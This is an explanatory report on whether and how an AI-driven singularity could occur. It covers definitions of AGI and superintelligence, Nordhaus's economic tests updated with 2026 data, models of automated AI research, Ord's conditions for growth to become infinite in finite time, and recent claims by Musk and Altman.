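The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought any measure of intelligence humans invented would be too human-centred to be accurate. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

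### Definitions with tasks and percentiles

In 2014 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *A Definition of AGI*, 2025). This definition relaxes Good's "all" to "virtually all" but doesn't specify which humans, which domains or how much counts as "greatly".

More recent definitions of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are meant to fill some of these gaps. AGI usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across many kinds of task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares several of these definitions, including "high-level machine intelligence", from a survey by Müller and Bostrom, and "top human-expert dominating AI", from more recent forecasting models. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous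 AI* (2025) gives a statistical definition of superintelligence.

| Definition | Compared with | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| High-level machine intelligence | A typical human | Most human professions | At least as good |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good |
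| Superintelligence on the Kardashev-style scale | Teams of experts, or the best existing software | Every family of tasks in a fixed set | A statistically significant margin |

A statistically significant margin can be tiny. On the Kardashev-style scale, the machine's average lead in a family of tasks has to be about twice its standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with 25 tasks requires an average lead of 4 points, but a test with 10,000 tasks requires only 0.2. A machine could pass this part of the definition without coming anywhere near Bostrom's "greatly". (The scale also requires sustained self-improvement, so a high score isn't enough.)

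The choice of tasks matters at least as much. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party claiming to have built AGI usually chooses the tasks, and can add or drop some afterwards. It also criticises definitions of this type for leaving "human" unspecified, which lets people pick a comparison that suits them. *A Definition of AGI* fixes its tasks in advance, but warns that its overall score could be misleading. As in Müller's problem, a single total can hide a complete failure in one area behind excellent results in another.

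Tasks may also be the wrong thing to count. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) separates definitions based on what a system can already do from those based on what it can learn to do. The second kind seems more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since nobody can write a test in advance for designing a machine that doesn't exist yet.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets AGI at roughly the median performance of people today. This is more precise than "human-level", but hardly anybody reaches the median at everything, so a machine that did would be more versatile than almost any person. The report also notes that people could, in principle, match a superintelligence at any task by inventing one and asking it to do the task. So the comparison has to be with people as they are now, without such help.

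Percentiles can define Chalmers's AI and, one task at a time, AI+. They can't define AI++, because a machine that narrowly beats the best person and one that does so by a huge margin both rank above 100% of people. Chalmers bases that margin on the distance between a mouse and the most intelligent human, which none of these tests can measure because they have no score for a mouse.

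## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by looking for its effects on growth. Governments publish figures on output, wages and investment, so anyone can check whether these are changing as a singularity would require.

### Unbounded growth and infinite output

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but output remains finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a finite date (a finite-time singularity).

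A Type I explosion can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then Y = AK, where K is the stock of capital, such as machines and software, and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. With steady technical progress, A rises exponentially and pulls the growth rate of output up with it.

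A Type II explosion can happen if machines do all the research. In the simplest version, A is the stock of ideas, output is proportional to A, and

dA/dt = kA^(1+φ)

Here k scales the rate of growth, and φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. The equation describes hyperbolic growth, so if φ is above zero, the value becomes infinite in finite time. The same is true in the full model, where research uses capital, which comes from output.

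The table gives an example of each, with numbers chosen so that both economies start out growing at 2% a year. (In the Type I economy, A starts at 0.25 and grows by 2% a year, s is 20% and δ is 5%. In the Type II economy, A starts at 1, φ is 0.5 and k is 0.02.)

| Year | Growth rate, Type I | Growth rate, Type II |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 70 | 17% | 7% |
| 90 | 27% | 20% |
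| 99 | 33% | 200% |
| 100 | 34% | no value |

The Type I economy passes 20% growth in about year 76, fourteen years before the Type II economy does. So a very high growth rate doesn't show that an infinity lies ahead.

Aghion and colleagues think Vinge predicted a Type II explosion and Kurzweil a Type I. They are right about Kurzweil, but Vinge had said in 1998 that he certainly didn't mean anything going to infinity.

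Research can get much harder even when φ is positive. In the chip figures that Thorstad cites, research productivity fell eighteenfold over 43 years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years in that time, φ is about 0.8.

Full automation is a much stricter condition. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, any task that still needs people eventually holds back all the others, however good the machines get. If tasks are better substitutes, a Type II explosion can occur when only some of them are automated.

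### Why substitution matters so much

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, built his tests around substitution. He published them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), drafts of which had circulated since 2015. In a revised draft, Nordhaus (2017) describes a hypothesis that information technology and AI "will cross some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". For his tests, he dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles the economy in under four years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, instead uses a threshold of 30% a year for the whole world.

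Nordhaus also handles the history of the word better than most writers, noting that the only source for von Neumann's use of it is Ulam's obituary of him.

Nordhaus begins by arguing that faster computers don't necessarily make the economy grow faster, because people also need things computers can't produce, such as food. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly people switch between two goods when their relative price changes. Suppose information becomes half as expensive compared with other goods. If the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much information relative to other goods, and relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls by about 30%. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, where relative spending stays the same.

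On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, with productivity growing by 10% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, spending shifts towards information and total growth rises towards 10%. If it is below 1, spending shifts towards handicrafts and growth falls towards 1%, a slowdown known as Baumol's cost disease after the economist William Baumol, who described it. Neither case is a singularity, since growth never exceeds 10%.

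The supply side has no such cap, because the economy produces its own capital. Nordhaus considers an economy that makes everything from labour and "information capital", which improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, labour limits output, and growth in output per person falls to zero. If it is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above 1, capital gradually replaces labour until information capital produces more of itself with almost no human labour. The growth rate then rises exponentially, which is a Type I explosion.

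In his simulation, the labour force is constant, capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. In year 80, wages are rising by 200% a year, although workers' share of income is shrinking towards zero.

Robin Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, observes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus quotes Good's argument in full, but his equations don't include an intelligence explosion. Capital improves by 10% a year whether the machines are primitive or superhuman. He mentions other models in which knowledge speeds up its own growth, but says that economists haven't taken their unbounded growth rates seriously, because productivity growth hadn't accelerated and the models assume that research has no diminishing returns.

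Nordhaus explains why AI might differ from earlier machines. An airline that cuts the number of pilots on each plane from two to one doubles its output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Like the infinity for a machine that stops failing, this one is harmless, because the plane carries no more passengers than before.

### Six tests and a wait of about a century

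Nordhaus applied six supply-side tests to the United States.

| What a singularity would require | Data | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Positive, about 100 years away |
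| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Capital stocks since 1960, adjusted for quality | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains showing up outside information technology | Productivity by industry, to 2014 | Negative |

The productivity result is the clearest. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grew fastest in the 1950s. From 2000 to 2014 it grew by only 1% a year.

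Nordhaus also tested the demand side, using data on 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by roughly 0.1% a year. Information technology did gain share as its prices fell, but the pattern was inconsistent across its six categories.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", but the dates behind this conclusion have much weaker support than the test results. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and in the simulation growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%. Extending the trend, which Nordhaus called "a primitive exercise", gives 2100, plus or minus 20 years, and the summary table rounds this up to 100 years. But the 80% level comes from one simulation with one assumed elasticity. A straight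 line is also an odd way to forecast an acceleration, because in the model a larger capital share speeds up investment, which then raises the share faster.

In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's article, one participant accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still saw a meaningful chance of one happening soon. The participant also complained that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model. Both the assessment and the criticism seem right.

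### The tests with data to 2026

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of economic indicators for AI. One page, *Tracking the economic singularity*, updates Nordhaus's work every month. The lab kept his tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share, and added others. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
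|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the whole supply chain, both for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |
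| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. To rate an indicator, it usually fits a trend to data from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have followed if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong. Six of the twelve indicators fall into these two categories, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed.

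An indicator can earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010, because the lab deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong ratings are for old trends of this kind, so they don't show that anything has sped up. They correspond to the two tests that Nordhaus had already found weakly positive.

The changes since Nordhaus's draft are smaller. He was surprised that computers and other information equipment were losing share. On the lab's slightly different measure, their share has returned to its early-2000s level. Electricity generation is growing a little faster than usual. Real interest rates were rated neutral in the June version and mild in July. Productivity growth, which Nordhaus considered the most important implication of the theory, shows no break.

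Estimates of productivity growth for a single year can differ a lot. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, but that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, gives about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. It also cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that spending on data centres and related capital produced roughly 90% of economic growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that growth therefore came from building AI, and is little evidence of how AI affects productivity in the rest of the economy.

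The lab dropped Nordhaus's other three tests. It found the elasticity too hard to estimate regularly, and it had no up-to-date source for productivity gains that official accounts leave out.

The lab also objects to the capital-output test. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity, but the lab expects the ratio to fall eventually, because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Nordhaus's own equations support this. Near his singularity, output per unit of ordinary capital grows exponentially. He adjusts capital for quality, which makes the ratio rise at first, but even the adjusted ratio levels off once production depends almost entirely on capital. A negative result on this test is therefore very weak evidence against a singularity.

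### A singularity within six years

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study the kind of feedback loop that Nordhaus left out. In their model, progress in one field of research helps research in others, as when better software helps engineers design chips. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, which arise because new ideas get harder to find.

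The four economists explain the basic condition in their World Commerce Review column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The condition depends on a single number, which plays the same role as φ in the simple equation above. If φ is below zero, the growth rate decays towards zero instead of exploding.

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simulation to trends in AI progress. It assumes that machines take over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and it produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough.

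Nordhaus's century and the six years estimated by Davidson and colleagues aren't directly comparable. Nordhaus extended existing economic trends, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume that one industry becomes fully automated and work out what follows. An economy could fail every one of Nordhaus's tests right up to that point. Growth can't literally become infinite, so the useful part of the result is that growth might become very fast within a few years of that automation.

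Other economists are more cautious. In a 2025 revision of their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would reliably cause a dramatic rise in growth, but that automating research alone might not be enough. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible but expects "weak links" to slow it. For example, he notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity and computers.

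### What output statistics can miss

Brynjolfsson said at the June launch that society can't afford to rely on "lagging indicators" of AI's effects. Yet his lab's tracker deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact instead of more speculative leading indicators, and the direct measures probably lag. Companies took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity, and Brynjolfsson describes a phase of investment before the "harvest".

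A change may also not show up in statistics. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would add almost nothing to measured output. In 2015 Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that productivity was already exploding but that the explosion didn't appear in official figures. Nordhaus replied that if unmeasured improvements in information technology were helping other industries, they would appear in those industries' productivity, and up to 2014 they hadn't. This is a good answer for technology that businesses use, but it doesn't cover free services that people use at home.

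A more basic problem is that Nordhaus tests for fast growth, whereas Vinge's singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence. A machine with that intelligence could exist while regulation or a shortage of chips kept the economy growing at 2%. Nordhaus expected the takeover by capital to "flash warning signals" long in advance, but it would do so only if it happened through the slow substitution of capital for labor in his model.

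A singularity that leaves no measurable trace can't be tested, so anyone could claim in any year that it had already happened. This is a strong reply to people who dismiss economic evidence without proposing anything better, but the trace doesn't have to be in the national accounts.

Interest rates are one alternative, because they respond to expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But rates reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong, and they also rise for many other reasons.

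Measurements of AI research itself seem more promising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, but also defines a milder "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Researchers could in principle observe this acceleration without waiting for capabilities to become infinite or for economic growth to reach 20%.

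*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proposes a way to check for a self-sustaining loop. It distinguishes the share of AI research tasks that machines can do from the amount of research they produce with a given amount of computing power. Treating the two as interchangeable would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The condition for an explosion depends on how fast each quantity grows relative to the inputs to research. These ratios could reveal a feedback loop well before it affected the wider economy, but unlike the national accounts, which are public, most of the figures needed to calculate them are held by AI companies.

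## Ord's conditions for a feedback loop to reach infinity in finite time

Most models of AI speeding up AI research get their singularities from the equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1. In August 2026 Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, concluded that a good deal of this result comes from the choice of equation rather than from AI. Each cycle of a real feedback loop takes time, and a model that includes this time reaches infinity in finite time only under much stricter conditions.

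### Where the exponent comes from

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential.

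Models such as that of Davidson and colleagues let the number vary. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, the amount of research done with a given amount of computing power is proportional to A. A therefore takes the place of L, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ exceeds β. Ord calls this a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because it multiplies the amount of research that machines of a given ability can do. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also make themselves more intelligent.

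Small changes in λ and β can determine whether there is a singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a Cambridge working paper, and these values give an exponent of 1.39. If A initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months, it reaches infinity in just under 17 months. But in Jones's equation, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same β, the exponent is 0.99 and there is no singularity.

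### Faster than exponential, but finite

Ord replaces the power of A with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the wait for infinity is the sum of all these times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A increases. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. Superexponential growth requires only that the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually rise above every fixed level, which is a weaker condition. If f is a power of A, growth is superexponential exactly when the blow-up condition holds, so someone who uses only powers will conclude that all superexponential growth is singular.

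The function A log A separates feedback loops that reach infinity in finite time from those that do not. If A grows at the rate A log A, then log A grows at a rate equal to itself, so log A grows exponentially and A grows doubly exponentially but remains finite at every date. If A grows at the rate A(log A)², then log A grows at a rate equal to its own square, so log A follows a hyperbola and both log A and A reach infinity in finite time.

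The table shows how many years four such curves take to reach various levels. They all start at A = 10 with a growth rate of 10% a year.

| Level of A | kA | kA log A | kA(log A)² | kA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 16 | 11.5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 25 | 15.4 | 9.9 |
| 10¹⁰ | 207 | 53 | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,280 | 106 | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 23.0 | 10 |

The A log A curve passes 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about a century. Its number of digits then continues to double every 16 years.

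A can stay small until just before a singularity. If A starts at zero and grows at the rate e^A per year, it goes to infinity after exactly one year, but one second before that it is only about 17.

Kurzweil preferred A log A because it avoids infinite knowledge, and Ord suggests how this form could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number because they learn a little from one another. Ord admits that only a narrow range of conditions would produce this form, and that duplicated work or a growing shortage of ideas could easily move growth away from it. He says he would have treated the case as a footnote if he had stopped at smooth equations.

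### Loops that take time

AI systems might help design chips, make training cheaper, adjust their own weights, or improve the software that runs them as agents. In each case, some time passes before one improvement can help produce the next. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the growth well, but in AI development they can last months or years.

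Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose it is always one year, A starts at 1, and each trip adds A² to A. The yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then more than 10 trillion. The smooth version of this rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year, but the stepped version never does, because a finite number of years contains finitely many steps and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if each trip adds a faster-growing amount, such as e^A, or if the generation time varies but never falls below some positive minimum.

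A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of superexponential growth, but only the generation time can show whether the growth is singular. In the stepped example, A doubles once in the first year and nearly 22 times in the sixth, so the average doubling time falls from a year to about 17 days, roughly halving every year. In the four-year model that people credit to Solomonoff, halving doubling times produce a singularity because each doubling completes a loop and speeds up the next one. The stepped example has no singularity because a whole year's doublings arrive together when the loop closes, and the next loop takes just as long as the last.

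### Two sums

If generation times do shrink, infinitely many loops may fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem says exactly when this produces a singularity. A goes to infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition and the second the boundlessness condition. The Zeno condition is named after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

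Both conditions are necessary, and together they are sufficient. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops are complete by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is finite. If the gains don't add up to infinity, A stays finite even after infinitely many loops. If both conditions hold, A passes any given level after a finite number of loops, all of which end before the sum of the generation times has elapsed.

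Ord shows with two examples that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 25 months. But the loop times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite total, so A never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These gains shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, and the loops all finish in about 100.6 years, so the process produces a singularity.

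The second example has a singularity, but it clearly could not describe a real process. After a million loops and about 13 years, A has gained only 14. Its gain reaches 100 after about 64 years and 1,000 less than two days before the singularity, when each loop lasts under 10⁻⁴³⁰ seconds.

The theorem nearly restates the definition of a singularity in a stepped process, and it doesn't specify what makes the generation times shrink. In Solomonoff's and Moravec's models, they shrink because A grows, so the size of the gains can still matter a lot through its effect on later loops. But the survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. A better training method might produce a much more capable model and still take three months to run.

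### If improvements don't wait for each other

Laboratories make improvements every day without waiting for the current generation to end, so Li and colleagues model improvements as accumulating continuously, but with each one adding to the supply of AI research labour only after a fixed delay for training and deployment. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity. During the first delay period, the labour available depends on A's past values, which are already settled, so A can rise only by a finite amount. The same is true of every later period.

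Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the exponents above, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a capability measured by a ten-digit number would need about twenty digits half a year later. The proof applies to this model, and the four authors say that it doesn't cover systems with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, the effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or computing power can speed up this compounding, but the length of the cycle limits how fast it can go. If the ratio is 2, for example, the effect of an improvement can at most double each cycle.

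### Singularities that depend on the measure

Nobody agrees on what A should measure, or on which scale. Ord shows that choosing between a quantity and its logarithm doesn't matter for detecting a singularity, because if the quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. For example, A could be a chess player's odds of winning or an Elo rating, which is a logarithm of those odds. The choice does affect whether growth is superexponential, because the logarithm of a doubly exponential curve is an ordinary exponential.

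A measure with a maximum can't go to infinity. The machine in the earlier example has a mean time between failures of 10/(10 − t) hours after t years. If failures occur at random, its chance of completing a one-hour task without a failure is 37% at the start, 61% in year 5, 90% in year 9 and 100% in year 10. The mean time between failures becomes infinite in year 10, which is what Ord calls a coordinate singularity, but the chance of success only reaches its maximum.

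He applies this to the best-known measure of general progress in AI, the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes human experts, fits a curve relating that time to an AI system's chance of success, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50%. Ord says that an infinite horizon would mean only that the system performs this kind of task with perfect reliability at any length. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and other systems might solve harder problems with less computing power.

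Under this definition, a system can have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable. If it succeeded at 60% of tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%.

The scale is also uneven well short of infinity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the horizon could come from crossing an easy stretch of the scale.

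METR has also warned that the tasks it had could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Ord thinks a runaway in the time horizon is unlikely, because the horizon measures how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works, so a longer horizon needn't shorten the time to the next generation. Computing efficiency is a better candidate. But unlimited efficiency might not help with tasks whose results can't be automatically checked for quality, and much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose results can be. A singularity in efficiency could therefore occur without producing a machine that outperforms people at everything.

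### A floor and a ceiling

Any real explosion would run into finite limits. People usually think first of a ceiling on intelligence, and Ord distinguishes several. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may impose lower ceilings. An explosion could also stall early because of a flaw in the system that started it. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and need not come close to omniscience.

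Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is particularly likely. The feedback loops differ enormously in length. Replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but this software is a tiny part of what makes a better AI researcher, so the gains would soon run out.

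Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a related reason to expect delays. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. Adding AI researchers helps only as far as they can divide the work. Trammell still expects an explosion, since the tools for dividing work will improve too. If those tools improve fast enough, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may take longer, or growth may settle at a faster exponential rate.

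Ord describes how an explosion with both limits might go. At first, people do all the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes superexponential. When generation times reach their floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off as it approaches its ceiling, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

Suppose each loop raises A by 10%, the first loop takes a year, and every loop is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a floor, infinitely many loops finish in ten years, and A becomes infinite. With a floor of one week, the loops stop getting shorter after about 9.8 years, when A is 37 times its starting value. From then on, A grows by 10% a week, or about 140-fold a year. It is about 90 times its starting value at year ten and more than 12,000 times a year later. If the ceiling is a million times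 the starting value, growth slows shortly before year 12.

### Why the record can't settle it

In the example just given, the models with and without a floor give identical results for the first 9.8 years. During that period, only a measurement of the floor itself could show which model was right.

Whether the integral or the sums are finite depends on what happens all the way to infinity, and any record covers only a finite part of that range. If A has grown at the rate kA² up to a million, it might continue to do so, or it might grow at the rate kA from then on and never reach infinity. A process that has been slow so far could also become singular later. Ord accepts that accelerating returns are some evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns are some evidence against one, but he says that nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from such data without strong assumptions about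 the form of the equation.

He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after that. Someone who knew only the standard equation would take this for hyperbolic growth. If the pattern continues, however, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold in the first year, and finite on every date. (Ord's formula treats the percentages as continuous rates. If they are ordinary monthly gains, so that A goes from 1 to 1.1, 1.32 and 1.716, growth is slower still, at about 310-fold in the first year.)

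Growth rates of 10%, 15% and 30% at three monthly readings fit a hyperbola that reaches infinity a month after the last reading. They differ from Ord's sequence only in the middle value, which is 15% instead of 20%, and measures of AI capability are much too rough to distinguish the two reliably.

Li and colleagues calculated how much data an observer would need to distinguish singular growth from steady exponential growth under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every new idea as it arrives, knows that ideas come either at a steady rate or at a rate that rises by a known percentage with each idea, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If each idea improves capability by 1%, the test takes 130 ideas and about 6.6 months, which leaves about ten months before capability reaches infinity. If each idea doubles capability, the test takes nine ideas and about 17 months, which leaves less than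 two months. If the observer doesn't know how much the rate rises, no fixed number of ideas guarantees a reliable answer. The test also considers only steady exponential growth and singular growth, so it couldn't detect the superexponential but finite growth that Ord thinks most likely.

Someone certain that a singularity was coming might still not know when. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that the ratio of λ to β is between 0.73 and 2.09, and a singularity requires a ratio above 1. They chose an illustrative probability distribution to match that range. If the ratio is above 1, the median wait under this distribution is about 17 months, with a 7% chance of more than ten years. The average wait is infinite, because ratios just above 1 give arbitrarily long waits.

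### What the argument leaves out

Ord's equations describe a single quantity, A, whose growth depends only on its own level. Real AI progress involves many abilities that improve at different speeds, and it also depends on money, chips and data, which change at their own rates. Choosing what A should measure is hardest for intelligence itself, and Ord says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He also doesn't estimate the minimum generation time, the number his argument most depends on, since a minimum of a few minutes would allow a far faster explosion than a minimum of three months.

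Ord's case against infinity is still strong. Growth could be singular only if the time needed for a complete loop of AI improvement eventually fell below any given length, and no known way of building or testing anything can become arbitrarily fast. The exception is a measure like the time between failures, where an infinite value just means that the system never fails.

Ord says that none of this makes the process safe. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary for policymakers, defines an intelligence explosion by this kind of compression, with years of progress in months or less, and doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord worries that AI capabilities would advance faster than safety research and society's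 ability to respond, and that larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate ones. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

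## Claims in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity has begun

In July 2026, a few weeks before Ord published his case against infinite growth, Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced that the singularity had already arrived. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which Musk helped to found and which competes with his company xAI. Both had been moving toward the claim for more than a year, and in December Altman seemed to take it back.

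### What Musk and Altman said

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| July 2025 | Musk | "We're at the beginning of an immense intelligence explosion" |
| February 2026 | Musk | A new social network for AI agents is the beginning of the singularity |
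| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 6 December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" |

According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, Musk uses "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, which is close to Vinge's definition. Musk's definition refers to a level of ability, so faster progress alone wouldn't meet it.

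Musk made the July 2025 remark at a live demonstration of xAI's Grok 4 model, Windows Central reports. In February 2026 he was reacting to a website where AI bots exchange messages, which Ma (2026) covered for Fortune in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. His first statement placed us at the edge of the singularity, and his second placed us inside it. But conversations between bots, however odd, are not evidence that machines have surpassed human intelligence.

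In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes something more gradual. He says AI tools already help people build better AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Kelly made almost the same point as an objection to Kurzweil, but Altman offers it as reassurance.

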